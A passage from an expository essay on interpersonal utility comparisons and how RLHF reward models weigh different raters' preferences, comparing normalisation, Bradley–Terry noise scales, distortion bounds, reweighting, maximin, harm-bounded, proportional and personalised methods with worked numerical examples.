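This is also called range normalisation. Its supporters usually defend it as a fair way to treat people, but Hausman's defence doesn't depend on fairness. If two people are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preferences satisfied, so he thought neither could be worse off than the other. In his view, a critic who believes that one of them has stronger preferences is relying on an idea of well-being other than preference satisfaction.

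The rule has a strange consequence when two people lead the same life and enjoy it equally, but one can imagine far greater bliss. It treats him as worse off because he is further from his best outcome. Hausman accepted this consequence and blamed the preference theory. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of the article objected that moving a bacterium from its worst state to its best would count as much as doing the same for a human. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally.

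Weintraub argues in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* that Hausman fails to establish premise 1, and that premise 3, if right, also threatens other plausible theories of what is good for people. Premise 1 depends on whether strength of preference is anything more than a position between best and worst. If one person's preferences can be stronger than another's throughout, normalising by range discards a real difference.

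### A person who cares strongly about everything

Normalising by variance means dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum did with money bids. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord (2020) defend it as a way to give everyone an equal say. We can test both methods on someone who cares strongly about everything.

Suppose a town has to answer four yes-or-no questions, one of which is whether to build a library. Xavier wants the library and doesn't care about the other questions. Getting his way on the library is worth 1 to him. Yasmin opposes the library, and getting her way on each of the four questions is worth 1 to her. Without normalisation, their preferences on the library cancel out.

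Xavier's best and worst outcomes are 1 apart, and Yasmin's are 4 apart. Taking all 16 outcomes as equally likely, his standard deviation is 0.5 and hers is 1. Dividing by these numbers gives each of them a different influence over the library:

| Method | Xavier | Yasmin |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 1 | 1 |
| Range | 1 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 2 | 1 |

Both methods reduce Yasmin's influence on any one question because she cares about several. It takes four people like her to balance Xavier under range normalisation and two under variance normalisation. With n questions instead of four, her influence on each would be 1/n of his under range normalisation and 1/√n under variance normalisation. As with the money bids, multiplying all her utilities by ten would change nothing.

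Whether this is a fault depends on what Yasmin's utilities mean. If everyone should have the same total influence, it is reasonable for her to have less influence over the library, since she also has a say on three questions that don't interest Xavier. But if the four decisions affect her home, job, health and children, and she has more at stake than he does, normalising gives her too little weight. The utilities alone don't show which description is right.

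The result also depends on which options we include. Suppose Ann gives A a utility of 0 and B a utility of 10. Dividing by her range of 10 makes the gap between them 1. Adding option C, which Ann gives −90, increases her range to 100 and shrinks the gap to 0.1, so she loses nine tenths of her influence over a choice between A and B. Under variance normalisation, adding C also shrinks the gap about ninefold.

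This violates Arrow's independence condition, and Sen's result explains why such methods can't avoid doing so. If utilities have no common unit, a person's utilities for two options don't show how strongly she prefers one to the other, so any measure of strength has to draw on other options. Hausman would measure it against everything she has ever conceived of instead of the options on offer. Her influence would then depend on her imagination rather than the agenda. A different approach uses the smallest improvement a person can notice as a common unit.

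### Combining choices instead of utilities

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey try to keep a form of utilitarianism without comparing strengths of preference. They combine how often people choose each option instead of how much utility people get from it. In their example, 90 per cent of population 1 and 30 per cent of population 2 would choose A, so a planner who weights the populations equally chooses A 60 per cent of the time. Tripling population 2's utilities changes which option has the higher total utility, but the planner still chooses A 60 per cent of the time because the same people still prefer it.

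The justification for this is a new version of the rule that a group should respect unanimous agreement. If every population is more likely to choose x than y from a set of options, the planner must be too. The same applies to any statement about a weighted sum of the choice probabilities. In the example, both populations choose B at least 10 per cent of the time, so the planner must as well. A planner who adds up utilities with equal weights breaks the rule by choosing A every time.

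The main theorem covers choices among gambles and assumes that people's utilities can vary at random and that ties have zero probability. It shows that a planner respects all such agreements if and only if her choices come from a weighted average of the individuals' random utilities, with the same weights for every set of options. In effect, she picks a person at random and chooses as that person would. Wojtowicz and colleagues found a similar lottery for pooled training, but it matched each person's average benefit rather than every choice.

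The approach has an advantage when we don't know how strongly people feel. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey report that, as long as every group has a positive weight, the lottery achieves at least some fixed fraction of the highest possible total welfare, however strongly people actually feel. Adding up utilities on an arbitrary scale has no such guarantee, because it may always favour a group that has very little at stake.

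They use the same idea to defend judging a price change by its median effect on people instead of its average effect. Suppose the change is worth $30 to one person and costs two others $5 each. The average is a gain of $6.67, but the median is a loss of $5. Raising the first person's gain to $300 would increase the average and leave the median the same. Using the median therefore avoids having to decide how much a very large gain should count, but it also ignores the size of that gain when it is real.

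The drawback is that the planner has to choose at random, which is awkward for a decision such as whether to build a bridge. She also still needs weights. In the opening example, equal weights give B a two-thirds chance, whether or not we double anyone's units. If the planner believes that the person who prefers A has more at stake, she can raise his weight from a third to a half and give the options equal chances. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey allow such judgements to inform the weights, but she can't tell from people's choices alone whether her belief is correct.

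## How reward models weigh one rater against another

A reward model has to balance different raters' preferences against each other, although the developer never sets an exchange rate between them. The exchange rate comes from how consistently each person chooses. For a rater who prefers A to B by an amount u, we can write the Bradley–Terry formula as

P(A over B) = σ(u / s)

where s is her noise scale, a measure of how inconsistently she chooses between options of a given difference in value. With a small s she nearly always picks the option she prefers, and with a large s her choices are close to coin flips.

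Suppose Priya prefers A by 1 and Tom prefers B by 1, but Priya's noise scale is 0.5 and Tom's is 2. Priya picks A 88 per cent of the time (σ(2) = 0.88), and Tom picks it 38 per cent of the time (σ(−0.5) = 0.38). If they judge equally often, A wins 63 per cent of the judgements and scores 0.53 higher than B. Their preferences are equally strong, but A scores higher because Priya judges more consistently.

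The standard fit sets everyone's noise scale to 1, so it estimates that Priya prefers A by 2 and Tom prefers B by 0.5. More comparisons won't correct these estimates, because choices depend only on u/s, the ratio of preference strength to noise scale. Using one noise scale for everyone is therefore an interpersonal comparison, since it assumes that people who choose equally consistently also care equally.

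### Noticeable differences as a common unit

Some economists have proposed a similar unit on purpose. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Edgeworth suggested that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive should count equally for everyone. Yew-Kwang Ng derived the same unit in 1975 from a mild majority principle, under which a change is good if at least half the people prefer it and the rest are indifferent. The indifferent people may each lose slightly less than they can notice, so one person's noticeable gain has to outweigh another's unnoticeable loss. More recently, Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa have defended a sum of utilities that weights each person by the inverse of her just-noticeable difference.

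None of these economists was describing reward models, so the parallel is an interpretation, though a close one. Suppose a difference is just noticeable when a person picks the better option 75 per cent of the time. That happens when u = 1.1 × s, so the just-noticeable difference is 0.55 for Priya and 2.2 for Tom. Priya's preference is therefore 1.8 just-noticeable differences, and Tom's is 0.46. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to one person's choices measures that person's preferences in these units, up to a constant factor.

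The main objection is that people who notice smaller differences don't necessarily gain more from them. A professional taster may distinguish twenty grades of a wine where a casual drinker distinguishes four, but it doesn't follow that good wine adds five times as much to the taster's life. Edgeworth accepted unequal treatment and thought people with a greater capacity for pleasure should receive more.

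The objection is stronger for paid raters, whose consistency depends partly on their working conditions. Someone who rates in her second language, or hurries because she is paid per item, will make more mistakes, so her ratings will count for less. Giving her more time would increase her influence without changing what she wants. But we can at least measure the unit, which partly answers Robbins's complaint that no test can compare two people's satisfaction.

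### When the vote and the average disagree

Even if everyone has the same noise scale, pooled comparisons can favour the response with the lower average utility. In the two-group example, group 1 prefers A 90 per cent of the time and group 2 prefers it 30 per cent. Suppose everyone in a group has the same preference and a noise scale of 1. The size of each group's preference is then the logarithm of the odds, which is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in favour of A for group 1 and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in favour of B for group 2.

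| Group 1's share | A's pooled win rate | Average preference for A | Winner by votes | Winner by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 54% | 0.37 | A | A |
| 30% | 48% | 0.07 | B | A |
| 25% | 45% | −0.09 | B | B |

As group 1's share falls, the winner by vote changes at 33.3 per cent and the winner by average changes at 27.8 per cent, so the two methods give different winners between those shares.

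Pooled win rates and average utility can disagree because σ, the curve that converts the strength of a preference into the chance of choosing an option, flattens out. Raising a preference from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to that chance, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 3. Strong preferences therefore affect votes less than their size would suggest. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70 per cent of people prefer an option by 1 and the other 30 per cent strongly oppose it. If the minority's preference has size 3, the option gets 53 per cent of the votes but lowers average utility by 0.2. Even if the minority's preference were a thousand times larger, the option would still get 51 per cent. According to Halpern and colleagues, we can reliably infer average utility from pooled win rates only if the chance of choosing an option rises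 in a straight line with the strength of preference.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated each possible answer as a response and estimated its value to Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda score, and "not at all likely" had the highest average value. But they selected this question as an illustration, and their method treats each political group as one noisy person, so it counts disagreement within a group as inconsistency.

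The 27.8 per cent threshold depends on the same assumption. A 90 per cent win rate for A in group 1 could arise because each member would pick A nine times out of ten, or because nine members in ten always pick A and the tenth always picks B. In the second case, the win rate does not measure how much anyone cares.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that repeating questions, which helps to separate mistakes from dissent, can also distinguish these two cases. When group 1 has a 30 per cent share, two randomly chosen raters disagree about half the time in both cases. But a rater who answers the same question twice contradicts herself 35 per cent of the time in the first case and never in the second. The rate at which two raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater contradicts herself, measures how much of the disagreement is stable. Letting raters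 abstain would also reveal who has no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on synthetic data, with 512 anonymous judgements per question plus up to 64 repeats. A developer with only one judgement per prompt would have to combine evidence from similar prompts.

### How much average utility a method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average utility relying on comparisons can lose in the worst case. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model the method produces. With a distortion of 4, users get a quarter of the average utility that was possible.

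Their analysis makes four main assumptions:

- Each person's utility for every response lies between 0 and 1.
- Everyone follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the same consistency k, which is 1 divided by the noise scale.
- The developer can collect unlimited comparisons.
- The trained model can produce any mix of responses to each prompt, within any limit on how far it may move from the starting model.

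The first two put everybody on a common scale from the start. If each person supplies only one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

Ordinary RLHF with no penalty for moving away from the starting model has a distortion of at most D². When k is large, its worst-case distortion is at least roughly k, which is about twice the best possible guarantee.

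| Consistency k | How often a rater picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee (D) | Upper limit for ordinary RLHF (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Nash learning from human feedback achieves D exactly. It trains the language model directly on pairwise win rates, without a reward model. It aims for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time. This guarantee doesn't depend on the starting model or on how the developer chooses the pairs.

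The guarantees get worse as raters become more consistent, because a rater's mistakes are evidence of how strong her preferences are. People make more mistakes when they care less, so someone who always picks her favourite gives no sign of how much she prefers it.

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which extra noise improves the result. Two types of rater are equally common. The first type values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the second values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value, 5. When the noise scale is 1, the first response has the highest Borda score, at 53.6 per cent against 51.1 per cent for the second. When the noise scale is 2, the second response leads by 53.4 per cent to 52.0 per cent.

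A case behind the lower limit shows that comparisons can fail to reveal the best response. Suppose k is 5, and 2.5 per cent of raters get a utility of 1 from response A and nothing from any other. The rest get nothing from A and 0.01 from each of the others. Every pair then splits almost exactly 50–50, so no method can identify A, although its average utility is 2.5 times that of any other response. But the averages are only 0.025 and 0.01, so a large ratio can correspond to a small loss in utility.

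Ordinary RLHF can do much worse when there is a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with k. Their construction works roughly like this when k is 10:

1. One rater in 5,000 gets a utility of 1 from B and nothing from A or C. Everyone else gets 0.1 from A, nothing from B and 1 from C.
2. Nearly all comparisons are against C, which almost always wins. B beats it slightly more often than A does (0.025 against 0.022 per cent), so B gets a higher score than A.
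3. The starting model almost never produces C, and the limit stops it from learning to.
4. Training therefore makes the model produce B, for an average utility of 0.0002. A would have given 0.1.

A developer would need millions of comparisons to detect the difference in step 2, so this case isn't realistic. It also requires raters to compare responses very different from those the starting model usually writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses match the model's usual ones.

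### Rater types that pairwise choices hide

Average utility would be easier to estimate if a developer knew which types of rater were in the data. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one pairwise comparison per person isn't enough to identify these types, however many people take part. Suppose half the raters like long answers and the other half like short ones just as strongly. Raters will split 50–50 between any two answers that differ only in length, as they would if nobody cared about length.

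Asking each person to choose the best of three answers can distinguish raters who are indifferent to length from two types with opposite preferences. If raters are indifferent, a long, a medium and a short answer each get a third of the choices. If each step in length raises an answer's score by 2 for one type and lowers it by 2 for the other, the medium answer gets only 12 per cent. Chidambaram and colleagues, drawing on an earlier result from econometrics, say that such choices identify the whole distribution of types, provided that each person's score for a response is a weighted sum of known features and raters see sufficiently varied sets of responses.

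They also suggest that any fixed number of pairwise comparisons per person would fail, but they prove this only for one comparison per person. Halpern and colleagues report that two can be enough under some structural conditions. In the example with long and short answers, a second comparison would help because a rater who chose the longer answer once would usually do so again. The developer would need to record that both choices came from the same person.

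### Estimating average utility

Shirali and colleagues argue that average utility is the natural target for a single model that serves everyone. Comparisons reveal only differences in utility, so adding a constant to all of one type's utilities leaves the data unchanged. As the example of Ann and Bob showed, adding a constant can change the winner under maximin but not under a sum. They prove that only weighted sums are unaffected by such changes, and choose equal weights for individuals because unequal ones would need a strong justification. The argument depends on a common noise scale. If each type could have its own units, the weights could be anything, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Shirali and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons.

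Aouad and colleagues get around this by adding an assumption. The standard loss fits scores to win rates, while theirs depends only on whether the response the rater chose has the higher score. They show that their method, the sign estimator, ranks responses by average utility if people's departures from the average are symmetric, so that for everyone who likes a response more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount. When the average preference between two responses is zero, symmetry makes the vote even, so a majority for A always means that A has the higher average. The two-group example is not symmetric when group 1 has a 30 per cent share, and the sign estimator would then rank B higher.

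In a test with simulated people modelled on real users, the sign estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent, even though such people don't have to satisfy symmetry either. The conference version of *The Sign Estimator* also reports that the estimator makes better predictions than the standard method on real human feedback. However, it learns more slowly. When utilities are weighted sums of features, halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons, instead of the four times that is usual in statistics.

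Aouad and colleagues also criticise the standard fit for giving too little influence to people who choose confidently. Their conclusion differs from that of the Priya and Tom example because they set everyone's noise scale to 1, so they would count Priya's preference as 2 and Tom's as 0.5. By that measure she should have four times his influence, but she moves the win rate away from 50 per cent only about three times as far as he does (38 points against 12). If both preferences really have size 1, the standard fit gives her too much influence.

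Shirali and colleagues propose two methods that use information about the raters. The first corrects for the spread of preferences:

average of σ(u) ≈ σ(average u) + ½ × σ″(average u) × variance of u

Here σ″ measures how sharply the curve bends. To estimate the variance, the developer needs a second judgement from the same person alongside each comparison. This correction doesn't always help. When group 1 has a 30 per cent share, A leads by 0.07 on average, but the standard fit puts B ahead by 0.08 and the corrected fit by 0.16. The developer can't tell from the variance that the smaller group has the stronger preference.

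Their second method collects a judgement from every type on every pair, and trains only on pairs where all the types agree. It works because the odds of everyone picking A rather than everyone picking B are the product of the individual odds, so the logarithms of the individual odds add. With one rater from each of our two groups, both pick A 27 per cent of the time and both pick B 7 per cent of the time. The logarithm of 27/7 is 1.35, which is the sum of their preferences, 2.20 − 0.85. To give group 1 a 30 per cent share, the developer would collect three judgements from it for every seven from group 2.

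The drawback is that even with one rater from each group, the other 66 per cent of the judgements go unused, and ten evenly divided types would all agree only one time in 512. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss that trains the language model directly can use the remaining data and still guarantee the right answer. A developer could avoid this waste by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but this would require more training and storage.

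| Method | Data needed beyond anonymous comparisons | Winner when group 1 has a 30% share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | None | B |
| Nash learning | None | B |
| Sign estimator | None | B |
| Correction for variance | A second judgement by the same rater | B |
| Training on unanimous judgements | A judgement from every type on every pair | A |
| Averaging separate reward models | Each rater's type | A |

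The last two methods find the response with the higher average only if the groups have the same noise scale. Asking Priya and Tom the same question a thousand times would measure their 88 and 38 per cent precisely, but it wouldn't show that their preferences are equally strong. The developer needs evidence besides their choices to show that. Halpern and colleagues mention response times, which can carry information about strength of preference, though a quick answer may also come from a careless rater. The developer could also ask raters for money values, but differences in wealth would then affect the comparison.

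## Ways to choose or correct the weight of each group

A pooled result can change with its raters without being faulty. If replacing every rater with someone who disagreed left the result unchanged, the result would not reflect anybody's preferences. On factual questions, some raters deserve more weight than others. Suppose a doctor judges medical claims correctly 90 per cent of the time, and two lay raters each do so 60 per cent of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of the three is right only 79 per cent of the time, so a developer would do better to follow the doctor.

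A more serious complaint is that nobody chose or reported the weights. In the earlier recruitment example, an entry test and unequal workloads reduced group 1's share from 40 to 32 per cent, though nobody had decided to reduce it. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that any method of setting weights gives power to whoever sets them, but they point out that pooled training already distributes harm between people. They want these choices to be explicit so that others can contest them, and they leave open who should make them.

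Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object instead that the model's output changes too abruptly as preferences shift. If training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the model always gives response A when 50.1 per cent of people prefer it and never gives it when 49.9 per cent do. This objection would apply even if the raters represented the population perfectly.

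### Whose preferences should count

A developer could try to represent the system's users, the citizens of a country, everyone the system affects, or people with relevant expertise. The answers affect users directly, but counting only users leaves out people who stopped using a product because they disliked it. Citizens are a natural choice for a public service, although many of them may never use it. A system can also affect people who never see it, such as job applicants whose CVs an employer screens with AI, and no census lists these people. Experts are the obvious choice when a question has a correct answer.

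These populations can favour different responses. In the two-group example, group 1 prefers A 90 per cent of the time and group 2 prefers it 30 per cent of the time. If group 1 makes up 25 per cent of users and 40 per cent of adults, A wins 45 per cent of the judgements in a perfect sample of users and 54 per cent in a perfect sample of adults.

Weights can also reflect a product's purpose. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teaching assistant designed for guided practice. Its developer might give extra weight to students who prefer guiding questions to brief answers, even if those students are a minority.

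### Reweighting a sample

Once the developer has chosen a population, post-stratification adjusts the sample to match it. Each judgement gets a weight that depends on the rater's group:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the sample

Suppose group 1 supplied 30 per cent of the judgements but makes up 40 per cent of the target population. Its judgements get a weight of 0.4/0.3 = 4/3, and group 2's get 0.6/0.7 = 6/7. A's weighted win rate is

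0.3 × 4/3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 6/7 × 0.3 = 0.54

Without the weights, it would be 0.48, and B would win. To train a reward model on the adjusted data, the developer multiplies the loss on each comparison by that comparison's weight.

Unequal weights reduce precision because the result depends more heavily on a few judgements. The earlier formula for the effective number of raters also gives the effective sample size here, with weights in place of each rater's number of judgements. In this example, the effective sample size is about 95 per cent of the actual one. If group 1 had supplied only 5 per cent of the judgements, each of its judgements would need a weight of 8, and the effective sample size would fall to 28 per cent.

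HUMAINE, the leaderboard that compares demographic groups, needs such a correction because its raters came in similar numbers from large and small groups. Petrova and colleagues apply the population shares to the fitted scores instead of the votes. For each chatbot, they average the adjustments for the three age bands, weighting each by the band's share of the population, and do the same for ethnicity and politics. They sum the three averages, divide by √3 to keep the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as one, and add the result to the chatbot's overall score.

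Suppose young, middle-aged and older adults make up 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the population, and a chatbot's adjustments for these groups are +0.3, 0 and −0.3. The weighted average is −0.03, so age lowers the chatbot's score by about 0.017. Petrova and colleagues describe all their weights as census data, although neither the American nor the British census records party support.

Post-stratification can't help a group that supplied no judgements, because there are none to weight. HUMAINE's results can't represent India, for example, because all its participants were in the United States or the United Kingdom. Post-stratification also can't correct for traits that the developer didn't measure. HUMAINE did not stratify its sample by gender, education or socioeconomic status, so if its participants were more educated than the public, weighting by age, ethnicity and politics would probably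 leave much of that difference in place.

Reweighting can make an estimate worse if the raters are unlike the rest of their group. Suppose 90 per cent of the group 1 members who sign up for labelling prefer A, but only 60 per cent of the whole group do. The true rate in the target population is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 42 per cent. The unweighted sample gave 48 per cent and correctly put B ahead. Weighting raises the estimate to 54 per cent and wrongly puts A ahead.

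Even in a correctly weighted sample, the response with more votes can have the lower average utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a developer could fix this by choosing each rater's weight separately for each question, if people's utilities are weighted sums of known features. For example, when group 1 made up 30 per cent of the sample, A's average utility was 0.07 higher than B's, but the standard fit put B ahead. Raising group 1's weight to just over 36 per cent would give A a win rate of 51.7 per cent and a fitted lead of 0.07, matching its lead in average utility. The developer would have to know both groups' preferences to find that weight, and would need a different weight for the next question.

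### Training for the worst-off group

A developer can change what the model is trained to maximise instead of changing the weights. In MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024), the developer trains a separate reward model for each group, then trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' average scores. Chakraborty and co-authors report that win rates improved over ordinary RLHF by more than 16 per cent on average, and by over 33 per cent for minority groups.

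The size of a group has no effect on this objective, as long as the group supplies enough judgements to train its reward model. The result does depend on comparing the groups' benefits, and changing the zero point for those benefits can change the result even when the preferences stay the same. In the two-group example, group 1 prefers A by 2.20 and group 2 prefers B by 0.85. If we measure each group's benefit relative to a coin flip between the two responses, moving away from 50–50 hurts one group, so the model should give A half the time. If we instead count each group's benefit from its less preferred response as zero, the model should give A 28 per cent of the time, which gives both groups a benefit of 0.61.

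The developer also has to define the groups. A group of ten people has as much influence as a group of ten million, so recognising one more small group with unusual tastes could change the result for everyone. Kim and colleagues add that such methods generally require the developer to know each rater's group, which is often impossible in practice.

### Limiting how much anyone can lose

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose harm-bounded alignment, which maximises total utility on the condition that nobody's benefit falls below a chosen floor. To use it, the developer needs to estimate each person's preferences and list the questions people will ask.

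| | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving A to the first question | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Always giving C to the second question | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The model with the highest total always gives A and C, but leaves Bob worse off than a coin flip would. If the floor is zero, the best model still always gives C but gives A only 83 per cent of the time. Bob's benefit rises to zero, while Ann's benefit and the total both fall to 1.67. The developer could reach the same compromise by raising Bob's weight from 1 to 4/3. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in general, a floor is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it.

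Wojtowicz and colleagues used fitted preferences to test several floors on the 2,387 Community Alignment annotators, without training a chatbot. Maximising total utility and letting a randomly chosen annotator decide both left some annotators worse off than a coin flip, as pooled training did. A floor protected these people, but average utility fell as the floor rose. A small number of annotators who needed the protection accounted for this drop.

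Whether someone is worse off than under a coin flip depends only on her own preferences. Doubling all her utilities would not change the answer, so a floor of zero doesn't require comparing utility between people. Neither does a floor that lets each person lose at most a fixed fraction of the most she could have gained. But adding up everyone's utility does require a common unit, which in this test comes from how consistently each person chose.

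### Matching the share of first choices

Kim and colleagues want the model to give each response about as often as people rank it first. Their method uses ordinary pairwise comparisons and needs no information about groups:

1. For each response, find its lowest win rate against any other response. The share of people who rank it first can't be higher than this, because they would all have chosen it in that comparison.
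2. Divide each response's lowest win rate by the sum of these rates. The result is how often the model should give that response.

In the colour example, three people rank blue over red over green, and two rank red over green over blue. The lowest win rates are 60 per cent for blue, 40 per cent for red and 0 for green, so the model should answer "blue" 60 per cent of the time and "red" 40 per cent. These percentages match the shares of people who rank each colour first. A model trained by RLHF with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 would instead answer "red" about 95 per cent of the time.

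Pairwise comparisons do not always contain enough information to recover the first choices. Suppose half the population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks C over B over A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if half ranked B over A over C and half ranked C over A over B. The method outputs each response a third of the time in both cases, although nobody in the first population ranks B first. With M responses, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its share of first choices, or a fifth when there are ten responses.

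Kim and colleagues first tested the method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. They then trained a small language model on three sets of simulated preferences, about colours, the level of expertise in an answer, and its style. The table gives win rates against a randomly chosen film in the first test and against the original language model in the second. The last column gives the result for the least well-represented group. A value of 0.49 means that every response appeared at least 49 per cent as often as its share of first choices would require.

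| Test | Method | Win rate | Lowest proportion of a fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Proportional | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Films | RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Colours | Proportional | 61.6% | 0.09 |
| Colours | DPO | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Expertise | Proportional | 76.1% | 0.14 |
| Expertise | DPO | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Style | Proportional | 84.0% | 0.50 |
| Style | DPO | 84.8% | 0.38 |

The proportional method has lower win rates because it sometimes gives answers that most people don't prefer. In the two tests with realistic prompts, though, its win rate was less than a point lower. Kim and colleagues think errors by the AI model that classified the answers may have hidden part of the effect. The method needs about as much computation as RLHF and more than DPO.

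A developer can also move gradually towards majority rule by adding a parameter that favours responses with higher minimum win rates. With the parameter set to 10, the model in the colour example answers "blue" 92 per cent of the time. At the parameter's extreme, the model always gives the response that beats every other by majority, if one exists. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both guarantee this and give every response with a probability above some fraction of its share of first choices.

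The proportional method counts people equally and doesn't compare how strongly they feel. It defines a fair share by first choices alone, so the fair share of a response that everyone ranks second is zero. The method may still produce such a response, as it did with B in the example above.

### Choosing whom to ask

Ding and colleagues' method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), applies weights before the developer collects the judgements. An AI model first predicts everyone's preferences from written profiles. The developer can afford to replace only some of these predictions with human answers, and wants to replace those where it will help most.

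In this method, a person's "utility" is the accuracy of their training labels, measured as 1 minus the labels' average squared error. A human answer counts as having no error. WAPA estimates the errors of the first model's predictions by comparing them with those of three other AI models. If the first model gives a 90 per cent chance that someone prefers A and the others average 50 per cent, the expected squared error is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41. If the others also average 90 per cent, it is 0.09.

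WAPA repeatedly selects the question whose answer would most increase a weighted total across people. One setting gives extra weight to a group the developer chooses, and another to people whose labels are still inaccurate. In the stronger version of the second setting that Ding and colleagues tested, an improvement for someone whose labels are 75 per cent accurate counts 1.6 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 85 per cent.

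In the main experiments, human answers replaced 20 per cent of the AI predictions. Training on the resulting data closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap in average accuracy between a model trained only on AI predictions and one trained only on correct labels. The best competing method closed 50 to 59 per cent. In absolute terms, the two methods differed by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. The correct labels were synthetic, so the experiments don't show how well WAPA would work with real people's preferences.

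When Ding and colleagues gave a chosen tenth of the people double weight, with no extra weight for inaccurate labels, the accuracy of that group's training labels rose by 9 to 10 points. The group received more than a third of the human answers, and labels for the population as a whole became less accurate. But the choice of weights had little effect on the trained model, whose accuracy varied by at most 0.13 points on each measure in the two datasets where they compared four settings.

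WAPA compares people by how accurately the labels describe their preferences. It gives an error about someone's taste in poems the same weight as an equally large error about the medical advice they want, so it doesn't measure for whom the errors matter more.

### Restoring unanimous preferences

A fair weighting can still produce a reward model that contradicts everyone, as in the earlier example where no rater preferred c to c′ but the model scored c higher. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that a more flexible reward model does not always solve this. The problem can remain when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, or when it comes from a simple neural network of any fixed width with a suitable limit on the size of its parameters.

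They explain the failure with an example with only one rater. Suppose she cares mostly about politeness and slightly about length. Response a is much longer than b, while c is a little shorter than b and a little politer. She prefers a to c and c to b. If the total size of the reward model's weights is capped, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on length, because a's large advantage in length affects two of the three comparisons. The model then ranks b above c. When several raters disagree, large scores in either direction worsen the fit, which limits the weights in a similar way.

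Hollender and Kraiczy propose choosing different comparisons while keeping the standard kind of loss. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward model respects unanimous preferences if every pair of compared responses differs by the same amount and the differences are spread evenly across all directions. The model can still contradict a consistent majority ranking.

Real responses won't differ evenly in every direction, so the proof can guide dataset design but isn't a finished procedure. Respecting unanimity requires no interpersonal comparison, but it settles few disputes because, as Hollender and Kraiczy note, many raters will seldom all agree. They mainly have a different use in mind, where the "voters" are a few written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

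### Separate scores for different people

A developer can avoid some of these compromises by letting the score depend on the rater. A personalised reward model takes information about a user as an extra input, so members of group 1 can receive A while members of group 2 receive B. Changing the groups' shares then has little effect, as long as both groups supply enough data. WAPA's models work this way, and also predicted the preferences of simulated people who were not in the training data.

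Personalisation requires useful information about each user. Orlikowski and colleagues found that a person's own ratings help far more than her age, gender, race and education, so a developer may have to collect and store individual feedback. It also can't resolve disagreements about a decision that affects several people. A hospital can't allocate the same kidney differently for each member of the public, and a user's preference for detailed instructions on making a weapon doesn't settle whether a chatbot should supply them.

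Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed detecting hidden context with a distributional reward model, which gives each response a range of scores instead of one number. Suppose everyone values one response at 0.5, while half of the raters value another at 1 and half at 0. The averages are equal, but the ranges show that the second response divides people. A cautious developer could choose the first because its lowest score is higher. This choice again requires comparing levels of value between people, and someone still has to decide how cautious to be.

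The methods respond very differently to a change in raters. The table shows how often the model gives A in the two-group example when the starting model gives A and B equally often. RLHF and post-stratification use a penalty coefficient of 0.1.

| Method | Group 1 at 40% of the sample | Group 1 at 30% of the sample | Comparison between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 83% | 31% | Strength, measured by consistency |
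| Post-stratification to 40% | 83% | 83% | Strength, measured by consistency |
| Maximin, relative to a coin flip | 50% | 50% | Levels of benefit |
| Harm-bounded, with a floor of zero | 50% | 50% | None for the floor, strength for the total |
| Matching first choices | 54% | 48% | None, each person counts once |
| Personalised | A for group 1, B for group 2 | A for group 1, B for group 2 | None for private answers |

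### Asking the public for rules

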